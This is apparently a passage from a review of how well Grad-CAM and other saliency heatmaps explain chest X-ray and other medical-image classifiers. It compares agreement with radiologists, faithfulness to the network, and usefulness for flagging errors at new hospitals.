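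These numbers measure agreement with people, not faithfulness to the network. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that when a heatmap misses a lesion, they can't tell whether the map or the network is at fault. Good agreement is ambiguous too, because an unfaithful map could mark the lesion when the network had used a hospital tag.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found a similar gap. The peak of DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. They then tested whether implausible heatmaps indicate wrong predictions. They trained the network on X-rays from one US hospital and tested it on X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

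Their plausibility score divides the share of attribution on the chest by the share of the picture that the chest covers. If the chest covers 60% of the picture and has 90% of the attribution, the score is 1.5. The table shows how often a correct positive prediction scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence is how far the network's output is from its decision threshold.

| Score | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
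|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility of the Grad-CAM map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Plausibility was useful only in Hanoi, and confidence was better everywhere. Adding plausibility to an error detector based on confidence never improved it by more than 0.011. In Hanoi it made the detector worse, because the relation between plausibility and correctness was the reverse of that at the training hospital.

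An insensitive attribution method can't explain this result, because the heatmaps changed completely when Chapagai and colleagues randomized the network's last layer. On DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM's weighted sum is also an exact breakdown of the score at the last convolutional layer, as in CAM. Grad-CAM can be faithful in this sense without revealing whether the prediction is correct. The plausibility score is crude, however. A chest tube lies on the chest, so heatmaps from a network that relied on one could still look plausible.

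Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, measured agreement and faithfulness separately for models that answer questions about chest X-rays. To measure agreement, they compared the heatmaps with radiologists' markings. To measure faithfulness, they hid one patch of the image at a time to see which patches affected the answer. One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so a heatmap over the image could explain very little. The same two measurements would work for convolutional networks, although the models in this study are not convolutional.

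Studies of clinicians have had mixed results. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 images first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Familiarity with the images might account for some of the gain. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), none of the seven radiologists agreed that the heatmaps were specific.

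For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps of correct predictions. They judged that 95% matched the expected abnormality at least partly, but saw attention to image artifacts in 9%. Those nine maps help identify possible misleading cues, but testing whether the artifacts affected the predictions would require removing them from the images and running the network again.
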